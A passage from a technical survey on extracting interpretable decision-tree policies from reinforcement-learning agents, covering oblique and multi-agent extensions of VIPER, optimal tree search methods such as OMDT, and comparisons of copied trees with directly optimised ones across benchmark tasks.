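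For continuous actions, sloping borders are only half of the problem, because the action can also vary within each region. *ORCAID* uses oblique rules for such agents. Deproost and colleagues define each of their linear regions by a central state, called a codeword, and the student uses the function of the nearest one. This looks unlike MoËT's gate but has the same mathematical form. The squared distance from s to codeword c_j is

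$$\lVert s - c_j\rVert^2 = \lVert s\rVert^2 - 2\,c_j\cdot s + \lVert c_j\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every codeword, so the nearest codeword is the one with the highest c_j·s − ½‖c_j‖². This score is linear in s, as in the hard version of MoËT, so the borders between regions are again flat and can slope in any direction.

A policy with only a few regions is readable. In one mountain-car policy with three regions, the force in the middle region is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is the car's position and v its velocity. At x = −0.5, the force is negative when the car is still, so the car first backs up the left-hand hill. The force becomes positive once the car moves right faster than 0.016. In the rightmost region, the force is always 1, the maximum.

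Harder tasks need many more regions. The table shows averages over 20 runs, in which the method placed new codewords either where the teacher's critic gave the student's actions low values or at random:

| Task | Teacher's return | Return, placed by critic | Regions | Return, placed at random | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
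| Bipedal walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic reduces the number of regions by about two thirds on Lunar Lander and the walker. On Lunar Lander the return falls by a few points, well within the spread between runs. On the walker the return rises, but it is still more than a quarter below the teacher's. Lunar Lander has eight features and two continuous actions, so 56 linear functions contain 1,008 coefficients. Deproost and colleagues doubt that the borders between so many regions are simple enough to give a reader any insight.

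A mixture also removes a staircase only where the border between two actions coincides with a border of the gate. Inside each region, the expert tree still approximates sloping borders with steps parallel to the axes. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) reports that an earlier mixture of decision trees had this problem with a straight sloping border. Its own mixture combines a tree with a linear and a quadratic classifier, and the gate selects the type that suits each region. In one test, the gate assigned nearly everything to the quadratic classifier, which recovered the ideal border. The tests were ordinary prediction tasks, so they don't show whether such a mixture would make a good student in VIPER's loop.

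## Extracting trees for several agents that act together

VIPER copies one agent in an environment with no other learners. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at the same time, and the next state depends on all their actions. Each agent has its own policy network and usually observes only part of the state. Extraction must therefore produce one tree per agent, and each tree can test only what its agent observes.

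With several agents, the states that VIPER collects and the weights it gives them depend on which policies control the other agents. Suppose two robots have to cover two targets. If a teacher controls robot 2, it goes to whichever target robot 1 leaves free, so robot 1's tree rarely reaches a state where both robots crowd around the same target. If a poor tree controls robot 2, such states may be common. The harm from a mistake also depends on robot 2, since leaving a target is harmful only if robot 2 isn't already there.

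With several agents, the action value needs every agent's action as an input. Many multi-agent methods train such a function, called a centralised critic and written Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N), where x combines the observations of all agents. Agent i's network uses the critic only during training and afterwards acts on its own observation. Milani and colleagues built IVIPER and MAVIPER, two extensions of VIPER, on these critics.

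### IVIPER: one tree among teachers

IVIPER runs VIPER separately for each agent. While it extracts agent i's tree, the latest version of that tree controls agent i and the teachers control the other agents. Only agent i's actions need relabelling, because the teachers already choose the others' actions. The dataset stores agent i's observation for the tree, and the joint observation and all the teachers' actions for the critic. If the teachers have a separate value function for each agent instead of a centralised critic, IVIPER uses the ordinary gap weight.

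After the last round, IVIPER tests the candidate trees alongside the other agents' teachers and keeps the best one for each agent. No tree depends on another, so the extractions can run in parallel.

This works well for replacing a single agent with a tree. If trees replace all the agents, each tree acts alongside partners that it wasn't trained with. The problem resembles the one with behaviour cloning, because the training states were collected with better partners than the finished trees will have.

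### MAVIPER: trees that grow together

In MAVIPER, the latest trees control all the agents during data collection, so the dataset contains the states that the trees reach as a team. MAVIPER also changes the weights. With π*_i for the teacher of agent i and −i for all the other agents, the two weights are

$$\text{IVIPER:}\quad \tilde\ell_i(x) = Q_i\big(x,\pi^*_i,\pi^*_{-i}\big) - \min_{a_i} Q_i\big(x,a_i,\pi^*_{-i}\big)$$

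$$\text{MAVIPER:}\quad \tilde\ell_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[\,Q_i\big(x,\pi^*_i,a_{-i}\big) - \min_{a_i} Q_i\big(x,a_i,a_{-i}\big)\Big]$$

IVIPER fixes the other agents' actions at their teachers' choices, while MAVIPER averages over everything the others could do. An invented example shows the difference. Two robots share a reward of 10 points, each has two actions, and the average counts both of the partner's actions equally. The table gives the weights for robot 1's tree:

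| The team scores if | IVIPER | MAVIPER |
|---|---|---|
| The robots go to different doors | 10 | 5 |
| At least one robot presses a button (both teachers do) | 0 | 5 |
| Robot 1 presses a button, whatever robot 2 does | 10 | 10 |
| Robot 2 presses a button, whatever robot 1 does | 0 | 0 |

The state with the button that either robot can press has no weight in IVIPER, because robot 2's teacher would press it anyway. MAVIPER gives this state some weight, which makes sense when robot 2's tree might fail. But MAVIPER also halves the weight of the state with the two doors, where the robots most need to coordinate. If robot 2 goes to the wrong door, robot 1's usual choice earns nothing, and no other choice can earn less, so this half of the average is zero. Averaging over all the partner's actions also counts mistakes that a reasonable tree would seldom make.

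MAVIPER then grows the trees one level at a time, taking the agents in turn, until all the trees reach the maximum depth. Before adding each level, it predicts for every state in the data whether each agent's finished tree will choose the teacher's action. Since the trees are still incomplete, it follows the state down to the current leaf, fits a temporary tree to the data there and uses that tree's output.

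If too few of these predictions are correct, MAVIPER drops the state before choosing the next test. In their experiments, Milani and colleagues set the minimum at one less than the number of agents, so with three agents, a state stays only if at least two trees are likely to get it right. The filter saves the tree's few tests for other states, because one agent's correct action achieves little when its partners act wrongly. But some of the states it removes, which several trees are likely to get wrong, may be critical.

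MAVIPER does not change the labels, so each tree still learns its teacher's action, and that teacher learned to act with capable partners. The trees coordinate only through which states they fit well. If robot 2's tree often sends it to the wrong door, MAVIPER does not teach robot 1 to make up for it.

### Results with one tree and with a whole team

Milani and colleagues tested both methods on three small two-dimensional simulations, with episodes of 25 steps:

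- In physical deception, two defenders must cover two targets. An adversary wants to reach one of them but does not know which, while the defenders do.
- In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three targets without colliding.
- In predator-prey, two predators chase two faster prey around two obstacles.

Milani and colleagues compared IVIPER and MAVIPER with behaviour cloning and fitted Q iteration. They ran each method with 10 random seeds and evaluated the resulting policies over 100 episodes. The teachers were trained with MADDPG, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic for each agent. The trees had a maximum depth of 6 or less.

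The performance ratio is the team's performance with trees divided by its performance with teachers. For the individual ratio, a tree replaces one agent, and for the joint ratio, trees replace the whole team. With trees of depth 6, MAVIPER's individual ratio was above 0.75 on every task, and IVIPER's was too, except for the adversary in physical deception.

Joint performance separates the methods more clearly. On cooperative navigation, a single tree did about equally well whichever method produced it, but when trees controlled all three agents, MAVIPER's team was significantly better than the others at every depth. The next table shows the results at depth 4 when a whole team uses trees and its opponents are teachers:

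| Team and measure | Teachers | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Behaviour cloning | Fitted Q iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: cover both targets | 90% | 76% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| Defenders: adversary reaches its target | 62% | 71% | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| Predators: contacts with prey (higher is better) | 2.54 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Prey: contacts with predators (lower is better) | 2.54 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 5.82 | 4.98 |

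The defenders' joint ratio is therefore 0.84 for MAVIPER, 0.36 for IVIPER and 0.29 for behaviour cloning. MAVIPER's predators reach only 0.54, so its trees still perform much worse than their teachers on that task.

Defenders can cover the targets without protecting them. A target counts as covered if a defender comes close to it for a single step, so both sides can succeed in the same episode. This happened in at least 47 per cent of episodes with MAVIPER's defenders. MAVIPER more than doubled IVIPER's coverage but lowered the adversary's success only from 77 to 71 per cent. The adversary did worst against the defenders from fitted Q iteration, even though they almost never covered both targets. When Milani and colleagues measured reward instead of coverage, MAVIPER's defenders did best at depths 2 and 4 but only matched IVIPER and behaviour cloning at depth 6.

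The prey results are also mixed. When a tree replaced only one prey, all the methods performed similarly, and Milani and colleagues suspect that even one prey's policy is too complex for a small tree. Each prey observes 24 numbers, while a tree of depth 4 checks at most four of them before choosing an action. Yet the pair of MAVIPER prey in the table had only slightly more contacts than the teachers, and the cloned pair had more than twice as many. Scores on this task vary a lot with the opponent, so a close match against one pair of predators doesn't show that the trees copy the prey well.

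### Opponents other than the teacher

A team of trees might do well only against the opponents it trained with. Milani and colleagues therefore played their depth-4 trees against five kinds of opponent, namely the teachers and the trees from all four methods. These are the average success rates in physical deception:

| Team | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Behaviour cloning | Fitted Q iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
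| Defenders | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Adversary | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

MAVIPER's defenders covered the two targets about equally often against every adversary. They were also the hardest to exploit when Milani and colleagues trained a new neural-network adversary to beat them.

The adversary has no teammates, so IVIPER and MAVIPER are the same method for it. No tree adversary succeeded in more than half of its episodes against any defenders, while the teacher succeeded in 58 to 77 per cent. The teacher apparently infers the right target from how the defenders move, and the trees lost this ability.

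In predator-prey, MAVIPER's predators averaged 2.51 contacts over all opponents, compared with 1.98 for IVIPER's. Its prey averaged 1.76, compared with 2.16 for IVIPER's. The prey from fitted Q iteration averaged 2.40 in the detailed results. The published summary gives 1.11 for them, which seems to be a mistake, since that is the teachers' average in the detailed results.

### Why MAVIPER's defenders split up

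The defenders' trees may explain the difference in coverage. Milani and colleagues calculated how much each feature contributed to the depth-4 trees in five of their runs. In MAVIPER's trees, defender 1 relied mostly on the position of target 2, and defender 2 on the position of target 1. In IVIPER's trees, both defenders relied mostly on the target the adversary wants.

A single defender with a competent partner can reasonably choose the real target, since the partner's teacher will cover whichever target is left. Two trees that both rely on such a partner go to the same target, which also reveals to the adversary which target is real. This explanation fits the results, but feature importance shows only which features a tree uses, not how it uses them.

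An ablation test (removing one part of a method at a time) supports both of MAVIPER's changes to tree fitting. In the physical deception task, with trees of depth 4, the defenders did worse when fitting did not use the other trees' predictions, and also when it used IVIPER's weights instead of MAVIPER's. Performance dropped more when both defenders used trees than when only one did.

The new weights' contribution on this task is less clear. When a team has opponents, the printed formula averages over the opponents' actions but does not specify the teammates' actions. The test also covers only one task and one depth.

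### Shared weights instead of joint growth

Fitting temporary trees makes MAVIPER slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* proposes HYDRAVIPER, which moves the coordination from tree growth to the weights. All the agents in a team Z share one set of weights, based on the average Q̄ of their critics:

$$\tilde\ell_Z(x) = \bar Q\big(x,\pi^*_Z,\pi^*_{-Z}\big) - \min_{a_Z} \bar Q\big(x,a_Z,\pi^*_{-Z}\big)$$

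The minimum is over the joint actions of the whole team, while the opponents follow their teachers. In the two-robot example, this weight is 10 in all four states, so it accounts for the two doors and the button that either robot can press. But it also makes robot 1's tree fit states in which only robot 2's action matters.

After resampling, HYDRAVIPER fits each tree independently with any tree-fitting program. It also uses episodes more selectively. If few of the states collected so far have negligible weights, it runs fewer new episodes in the next round and saves the rest for later rounds, when the trees are better. To choose the final team, it runs more test episodes for candidates that score well or have had few tests.

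The comparison used trees of depth 4, 10 random seeds and the same number of episodes for every method. Besides two of the earlier tasks, it included simulations of real roads with three traffic lights in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt:

| Task | Measure | Teachers | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
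| | Runtime in minutes | – | 41 | 353 | 3 |
| Physical deception | Defenders' reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| | Runtime in minutes | – | 34 | 196 | 20 |
| Cologne | Queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| | Runtime in minutes | – | 564 | 625 | 228 |
| Ingolstadt | Queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |
| | Runtime in minutes | – | 1,262 | 872 | 187 |

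On cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER matches MAVIPER's performance in about a hundredth of the time, so growing the trees jointly does not seem necessary for this level of coordination. In physical deception, the confidence intervals of all three methods overlap, which makes MAVIPER's lead over IVIPER less certain than the 2022 coverage figures suggest. In traffic-light control, MAVIPER has the longest average queues on both roads, so the earlier claim that it coordinates agents better than IVIPER does not hold there.

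HYDRAVIPER performed worse on cooperative navigation when IVIPER's weights replaced its shared weights, and it also performed worse in Cologne, though less clearly. On the larger road, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced shorter queues than their teachers did, by a margin larger than the confidence intervals.

The minimum over joint actions becomes slow to compute as a team grows. The seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt have 1,944 joint actions. Splitting the lights into two groups of neighbours reduced this to at most 72 per group and cut the runtime by 20 per cent without hurting performance. In 2025, the researchers knew of no team of interpretable agents larger than seven, while other research on traffic control simulates hundreds of intersections.

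### Other approaches to teams

Some methods train trees without a teacher. *MIXRTs* (2022) trains a team of trees this way, using soft tests that send each observation down both branches with different weights. The trees also carry information from one step to the next, which helps when an agent sees only part of the state. Training without a teacher avoids copying partners that the finished team will not have, but soft tests are harder to follow than yes-or-no tests.

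In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted trees from the policies of simulated drones that search a grid for three targets and exchange messages from a vocabulary of 128. They returned to a simpler method, fitting one tree per drone to 100,000 recorded decisions without gap weights or further rounds. With five drones, the trees agreed with the networks in 97.9 per cent of held-out states, but at a depth of 15 each tree had about 1,800 tests.

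Even when each drone's tree agrees with its network in most steps, at least one drone in the team may often differ from its network. If the errors were independent, all five drones would match their networks in only about 90 per cent of steps. With seven drones and the reported agreement of 96.8 per cent, all seven would match in about 80 per cent of steps.

The form of the messages also matters. Two other kinds of network sent messages that were lists of continuous numbers. Farooq and Iqbal had to group these messages into 128 clusters, and agreement was only 86.3 per cent for one kind and 84.7 per cent for the other. A tree can test for a particular message code directly, whereas a continuous message may need many threshold tests.

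The trees' remaining errors affect teamwork more than safety. In a probabilistic model built from the trees, the five drones had a 0.3 per cent chance of a collision, compared with 0.2 per cent for the networks in simulation, and an 82.4 per cent chance of a coordinated capture of a target, compared with 86.1 per cent. About 68 per cent of the disagreements between the trees and networks occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7 per cent when it was within two cells of another drone.

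## When the teacher is too complex for a small tree

Among trees of the same size, the one that best copies the teacher does not always have the highest return. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot leaving a small maze, where each move has a 10 per cent chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, but representing it requires a tree of depth 4 because the right action changes from cell to cell in a staircase-shaped corner. A policy that avoids this corner takes 13.3 steps, and a tree of depth 2 can represent it. A depth-2 tree trained to copy the best policy would choose some wrong actions in the corner, and none of its training labels would show the other route.

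The guarantee for Q-DAgger allows for this failure. If no tree of the permitted size fits the teacher, the error term ε_N in the guarantee stays large however many rounds VIPER runs. The guarantee also does not show how much better another tree of the same size might be.

### Copied trees against the best trees

Measuring the difference requires finding the best small tree, which is possible only in small problems. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, did this for 13 problems with 16 to 2,424 states. They limited the trees to depth 3, or at most seven tests and eight leaves. VIPER's teacher was the exact optimal policy with its exact action values, so errors in the teacher can't explain a poor tree.

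Their own method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), has no teacher. It describes the decision problem and the tree in one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable x_{s,a} is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. With r(s,a) for the expected reward, γ for the discount factor and p_0(s) for the probability of starting in s, the program is

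$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a} P(s',a,s)\,x_{s',a}$$

The constraint requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals. Additional binary variables choose one feature and threshold for each test and one action for each leaf, and x_{s,a} must be zero unless the leaf that s reaches has action a. The solver also computes an upper bound on the return of any permitted tree, which proves that its best tree is optimal when that tree's return reaches the bound.

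The table gives normalised returns, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy without a size limit scores 1. OMDT had two hours per problem:

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | Time to prove OMDT's tree optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
| FrozenLake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 98 seconds |
| FrozenLake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | over 2 hours |
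| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 seconds |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | over 2 hours |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | over 2 hours |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | over 2 hours |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | over 2 hours |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 20 minutes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 minutes |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 minutes |
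| Stock ordering | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42 minutes |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | over 2 hours |

Vos and Verwer count 11 wins for OMDT, but three of these are ties, so OMDT is ahead on eight problems and behind on two. Some differences are small, but others are very large. In a game where a tiger chases an antelope around a 5 × 5 grid, VIPER's tree does worse than moving at random.

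A small tree is good enough on most of these problems, since OMDT's trees come close to the optimal return on eight of the 13 with seven tests. Copying the optimal policy exactly can take far more tests. On 3D navigation, a program that reproduces policies without error needed 68 tests to get the same return as OMDT's tree gets with seven.

### Leaves for places the student never reaches

In FrozenLake, a tree can waste leaves by copying its teacher. The agent has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the chosen direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability one third. The tree's only inputs are the agent's row and column.

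Vos and Verwer plotted the paths from 10,000 episodes on the 12 × 12 grid. VIPER's tree uses some of its leaves for the right-hand part of the grid, which the teacher often visits but the tree never reaches. Its remaining leaves don't steer it around the holes on the left, where its paths run. OMDT's tree uses its leaves for the part of the grid it crosses, and it avoids those holes.

Deeper trees did not fix the problem, at least up to depth 4:

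| Problem | Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake 12×12 | VIPER | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| FrozenLake 12×12 | OMDT | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| XOR | VIPER | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| XOR | OMDT | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At depth 2, VIPER's FrozenLake tree is nearly as good as the best one. At depth 4, VIPER's score falls from 0.30 to 0.19, while OMDT's more than doubles. VIPER's drop may be chance, because there were only three runs per setting. But the limit on tree size can't fully explain VIPER's weak result, since every depth-2 tree is also allowed at depth 4.

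VIPER's data contain many states the tree never reaches, even though trees play every round after the first. The teacher's episodes from round 1 stay in the dataset, and they can make up a larger share of the states than of the episodes. Suppose the teacher's episodes last 100 steps and the trees' episodes end in a hole after ten. Over 80 rounds, the teacher's round then supplies 11 per cent of the states but only 1.25 per cent of the episodes. The gap weights probably add to this, because a step into a hole has a higher weight near the goal than near the start. Near the goal, the teacher is almost certain to succeed, so the mistake loses nearly everything, whereas near the start the teacher may still fail later. Vos and Verwer did not rerun VIPER without the teacher's episodes, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from them.

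A later test suggests that the failure also depends on the set-up. Vos and Verwer ran VIPER on the same grid for *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, with a deep Q-network as the teacher and a limit of 16 leaves, the most that a tree of depth 4 can have. The tree nearly matched its teacher, with a return of 0.62 against 0.64. These returns are neither discounted nor normalised, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.19 above. The limit on leaves may have helped, because it lets CART grow some branches deeper than four levels and leave others short. The change of teacher could also be responsible.

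### Greedy splitting on XOR

In the XOR problem, each state is one of 200 random points in a square. The reward is 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, and the next state is drawn at random whatever the agent does. The student therefore visits the same states as the teacher. Every mistake lowers the reward by two points, so the gap weights are all equal and VIPER amounts to ordinary imitation.

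The right action is the same in diagonally opposite quarters of the square. A tree of depth 2 can represent this exactly by testing whether x is above 0.5 and then, in both branches, whether y is above 0.5. So the size limit did not cause VIPER's 0.34 at depth 3 either.

CART's greedy search is the likely cause. Any single vertical or horizontal cut through the square leaves about equal numbers of both actions on each side, so the Gini impurity stays at about 0.5. A cut at x = 0.5 is very useful for the next level, but it scores no better than any other, so chance differences among the 200 points determine the first cut. CART then needs more levels to make up for a poor choice.

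More rounds or better weights would not help here. A program that searches over whole trees, such as the one by Behrouz and colleagues for weighted data, could find the perfect tree from the labels VIPER has already collected. A larger tree also helps. In the later test with 16 leaves, VIPER scored 996.65 out of 1,000.

### When the best action is never a label

Two years earlier, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) raised the same general objection to VIPER and MoËT in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*. Their test problem, PotholeWorld, shows why copying can fail even when the student visits the right states.

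A car travels 50 units along a road with three lanes and earns one point per unit. In lane 1 it earns 10 per cent less. Lanes 2 and 3 have potholes, and the car loses five points for each one it hits. The only feature is the car's position. The car advances by between 0.5 and 1 unit per step in every lane, so here too the choice of action does not affect the next state. The potholes are at least one unit apart, so either lane 2 or lane 3 is always free. An optimal teacher earns 50 points by switching between these two lanes and never needs lane 1.

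A small tree cannot switch often enough. With the published pothole positions, 19 in lane 2 and 15 in lane 3, one can work out how the three possible single-leaf trees compare:

| The tree always uses | Return | True loss | Gap-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 1 | 45 | 5 | about 170 |
| Lane 2 | −45 | 95 | about 95 |
| Lane 3 | −25 | 75 | about 75 |

Lane 1 is by far the best choice, but it has the highest gap-weighted error. It differs from the teacher's action at every step, and each of the 34 potholes adds five points to its error, even though the car hits none of them. VIPER could not choose lane 1 anyway, because the teacher's labels never include it.

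A teacher can still be useful here. Its action values show that lane 1 loses only a tenth of a point per unit, so a tree fitted to a separate loss for each action, as in Li and colleagues' policy-improvement criterion, would choose lane 1. On FrozenLake, separate losses would not be enough, because they are still calculated as if the teacher acts after the tree's mistake.

Topin and colleagues compared VIPER with their own method, CUSTARD, which trains an agent to gather information before it acts. Before each driving action, the agent can make any number of comparisons between a single feature and a threshold, each with a small penalty, and it must choose the action from the results alone. These comparisons form a decision tree, so CUSTARD can train an ordinary neural network and then convert its policy into an exactly equivalent tree. On PotholeWorld, CUSTARD's trees earned more reward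 than VIPER's at every fixed depth tested.

Without a fixed depth, VIPER's trees that copied an exact teacher averaged 46.3 points at a mean depth of 9.2. One version of CUSTARD reached 49.2 at a depth of 9.7. Another averaged 45.4, less than a point below VIPER, at a depth of 1.0, or about one test, so it had apparently learned to stay in lane 1 most of the time.

MoËT's gating function would not help much on this road, because with a single feature its sloping borders are thresholds on the car's position, which an ordinary tree already uses.

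A complex teacher can also make the tree larger without lowering its return. In a production task with seven types of item, every VIPER tree achieved the optimal return, but those copied from an exact teacher averaged 6.0 levels, compared with 3.9 for CUSTARD's best trees. The exact teacher broke ties between equally good actions at random, which probably accounts for some of the extra depth, but the trees copied from a deep Q-network still averaged 5.7 levels.

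### The price of searching for the best tree

OMDT is harder to apply than VIPER because it needs the probability of every transition from every state, while VIPER needs only a simulator and a trained teacher. Cart-pole has continuous features, so it has no finite list of states, and an Atari game has far too many states to list.

The search is also slow. OMDT failed to prove optimality within two hours on six of the 13 problems, and after five minutes its trees still scored lower than VIPER's on seven. On tic-tac-toe, its depth-3 tree scored 0.43 and its depth-2 tree scored 0.61, which shows that the search was far from finished. VIPER took 21 seconds to find a tic-tac-toe tree that scored 0.80. On the other problems without a proof, the best tree may be better than OMDT's, so VIPER may fall further short of the best tree than the table shows.

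DTPAYNT, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is one of two newer methods that search faster. It first finds the best policy without a size limit and checks whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent it. If not, it divides the permitted trees into smaller sets and repeats the check on each. It drops a set as soon as the best policy for that set, even without the size limit, is no better than the best tree found so far. DTPAYNT can handle problems with hundreds of thousands of states if a good small tree exists.

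*SPOT* instead improves one tree step by step. In each step it looks for the tree T that maximises

$$\sum_s \Phi(s)\Big(r(s,\mathrm{T}(s)) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s,\mathrm{T}(s),s')\,V_{\text{old}}(s')\Big)$$

Φ(s) is the discounted number of visits the current tree makes to state s, and V_old is the current tree's state value. The formula has the same form as the separate action costs discussed earlier, except that the visits and values come from the tree instead of the teacher. In Ross and Bagnell's example of the two roads, the narrow road between the cliffs would now have a low value, because the tree tends to fall off. On FrozenLake, states the tree never reaches would have no weight. Each step is optimal only for the previous tree's visits and values, so the final tree is not guaranteed to be the best possible. Both methods still need a complete model of the problem.

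### Comparisons with trained networks as teachers

DTPO, the method in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, also evaluates a tree by its own results but needs only a simulator. It runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions did better or worse than expected, shifts the action probabilities accordingly and fits a new regression tree to them. Vos and Verwer compared it with VIPER on 17 problems, limiting each tree to 16 leaves and using deep Q-networks as VIPER's teachers. VIPER had the higher average return on ten problems and DTPO on seven, although several of the differences are within the spread between runs.

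Many of VIPER's failures in this comparison come from poor teachers rather than complex ones. On 3D navigation, the Q-network teacher and VIPER's tree both scored 0, while DTPO's tree scored 49.3. On the 500-step cart-pole task, VIPER's tree averaged 367, higher than its teacher's 306. Tic-tac-toe is a better example of a teacher that is hard to copy. The network scored 0.98 and VIPER's tree scored 0.67, but DTPO found a tree with at most 16 leaves that scored 0.86.

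Direct optimisation can also fail. On the 12 × 12 FrozenLake grid, DTPO scored 0.15 and VIPER scored 0.62. The agent earns no reward until it reaches the goal, so a method that starts from a single leaf has little to learn from, whereas VIPER learns from a teacher that can already reach the goal.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* compares SYMPOL with trees extracted from PPO teachers, both by VIPER and by a version of DAgger without gap weights. In LavaGap, one of the tasks, an agent has to get past a strip of lava through a single gap:

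| Task | Teacher | DAgger, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 5 | DAgger, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (500 steps) | 500 | 446 | 457 | 476 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −77 | −75 | −75 | −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −197 | −200 | −150 | −169 | −57 |
| LavaGap, size 7 | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.456 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.953 |

SYMPOL's trees average about 50 nodes on the control tasks, compared with roughly 60 for the depth-5 DAgger trees. SYMPOL's results on Lunar Lander and LavaGap show that trees of about this size can do much better than trees copied from a teacher. The gap weights barely change the results except on acrobot at depth 5, so they help little when the teacher is too complex for the tree.

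The comparison somewhat favours SYMPOL, because the researchers tuned its settings based on the tree's return but tuned the teachers based on the network's return. SYMPOL's score of −57 on Lunar Lander is also poor. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree with 32 leaves averaged 206 on the version with continuous actions, so both the copies and SYMPOL may be far from what a small tree can achieve.

The study calls the drop from network to tree "information loss" and measures it by Cohen's d, the difference in return divided by the spread, so a small change can look large when returns vary little. On mountain car, trees of depth 5 scored 97 and their teachers 95, an effect size of 2.0 in the trees' favour. The drop also combines the loss that is unavoidable for any tree of that size with the loss caused by copying, and only a comparison with other trees can separate them.

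### Giving old data less weight

If the teacher's early episodes fill the dataset with states the tree never reaches, an obvious remedy is to reduce the weight of those episodes over time. For example, multiplying the weight of all old data by 0.9 each round would give the latest seven rounds about half of the total weight. None of the studies discussed here tests this.

The remedy could help on FrozenLake, but not on XOR or PotholeWorld, where the student and teacher visit the same states. It could also make the student swing between different mistakes again, which DAgger prevents by keeping old data. Li and colleagues matched VIPER's return on Pong using only the teacher's states, so training on those states does not always hurt the student.

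### Choosing a teacher that is easier to copy

Teachers with the same return can differ greatly in how hard they are to copy. In the SYMPOL study, cart-pole networks trained with PPO and with A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm, all reached the full return of 500. Trees of depth 5 averaged 446 when they copied the PPO networks and 295 when they copied the A2C networks. At depth 8, the averages were 476 and 223. The study suggests that A2C's policies are less consolidated, but says that this needs further experiments.

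Optimal policies for the same problem can need trees of very different sizes. In some of Andriushchenko and colleagues' problems, one optimal policy fits into a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy that a standard solver returns does not fit into one of depth 5. Copying the solver's policy therefore requires a much larger tree without improving the return. Topin and colleagues avoided some of this complexity on PotholeWorld. When two lanes were equally good, their exact teacher chose the lane it would use next, which gave a simpler policy with the same optimal return.

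With neural networks, the easiest approach is to train several teachers, extract a tree from each, and keep the tree with the best return in fresh episodes. This helps only if one of the teachers happens to be simple. In the robot's maze, the optimal policy is unique and needs depth 4, so a teacher that a depth-2 tree can copy must take the extra half step.

### Improving the tree after extraction

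A method that optimises return can also start from a copied tree. The published evidence for this is about making the tree smaller. DTPAYNT reduced a tree for a problem with 1.5 million states from 236 tests to 22, losing less than 1 per cent of the optimal performance. The original tree came from an exact-copying program instead of VIPER, and the reduction again required a full model.

For problems with only a simulator, DTPO could start from VIPER's tree instead of a single leaf. On FrozenLake, it would then start with a policy that already reaches the goal, and on tic-tac-toe it could correct choices that suit the teacher better than the tree. The published experiments do not include this combination. Because DTPO fits a new tree in every iteration, it could also lose the copied tree's good choices in situations that 10,000 steps of experience do not cover.

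## Checking what an extracted tree says about the network

A tree that will replace its network only has to perform well, but one used to understand the network must also describe it accurately. VIPER does not directly optimize for this. It fits each tree to the network's actions in one collection of states, gives the most weight to states where a mistake could lose the most reward, and keeps the tree with the highest return. What a branch shows about the network therefore depends on those states and weights.

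### A flaw that only the tree had

An extracted tree can have a flaw that the network lacks, even when both get the same score. In the toy Pong experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the 31-node tree and the network both achieved the maximum score of 250, one point for every step the ball stays in play. But the solver found that under the tree's control the paddle oscillates and may miss a ball that starts near the edge of the screen, a flaw the network did not have.

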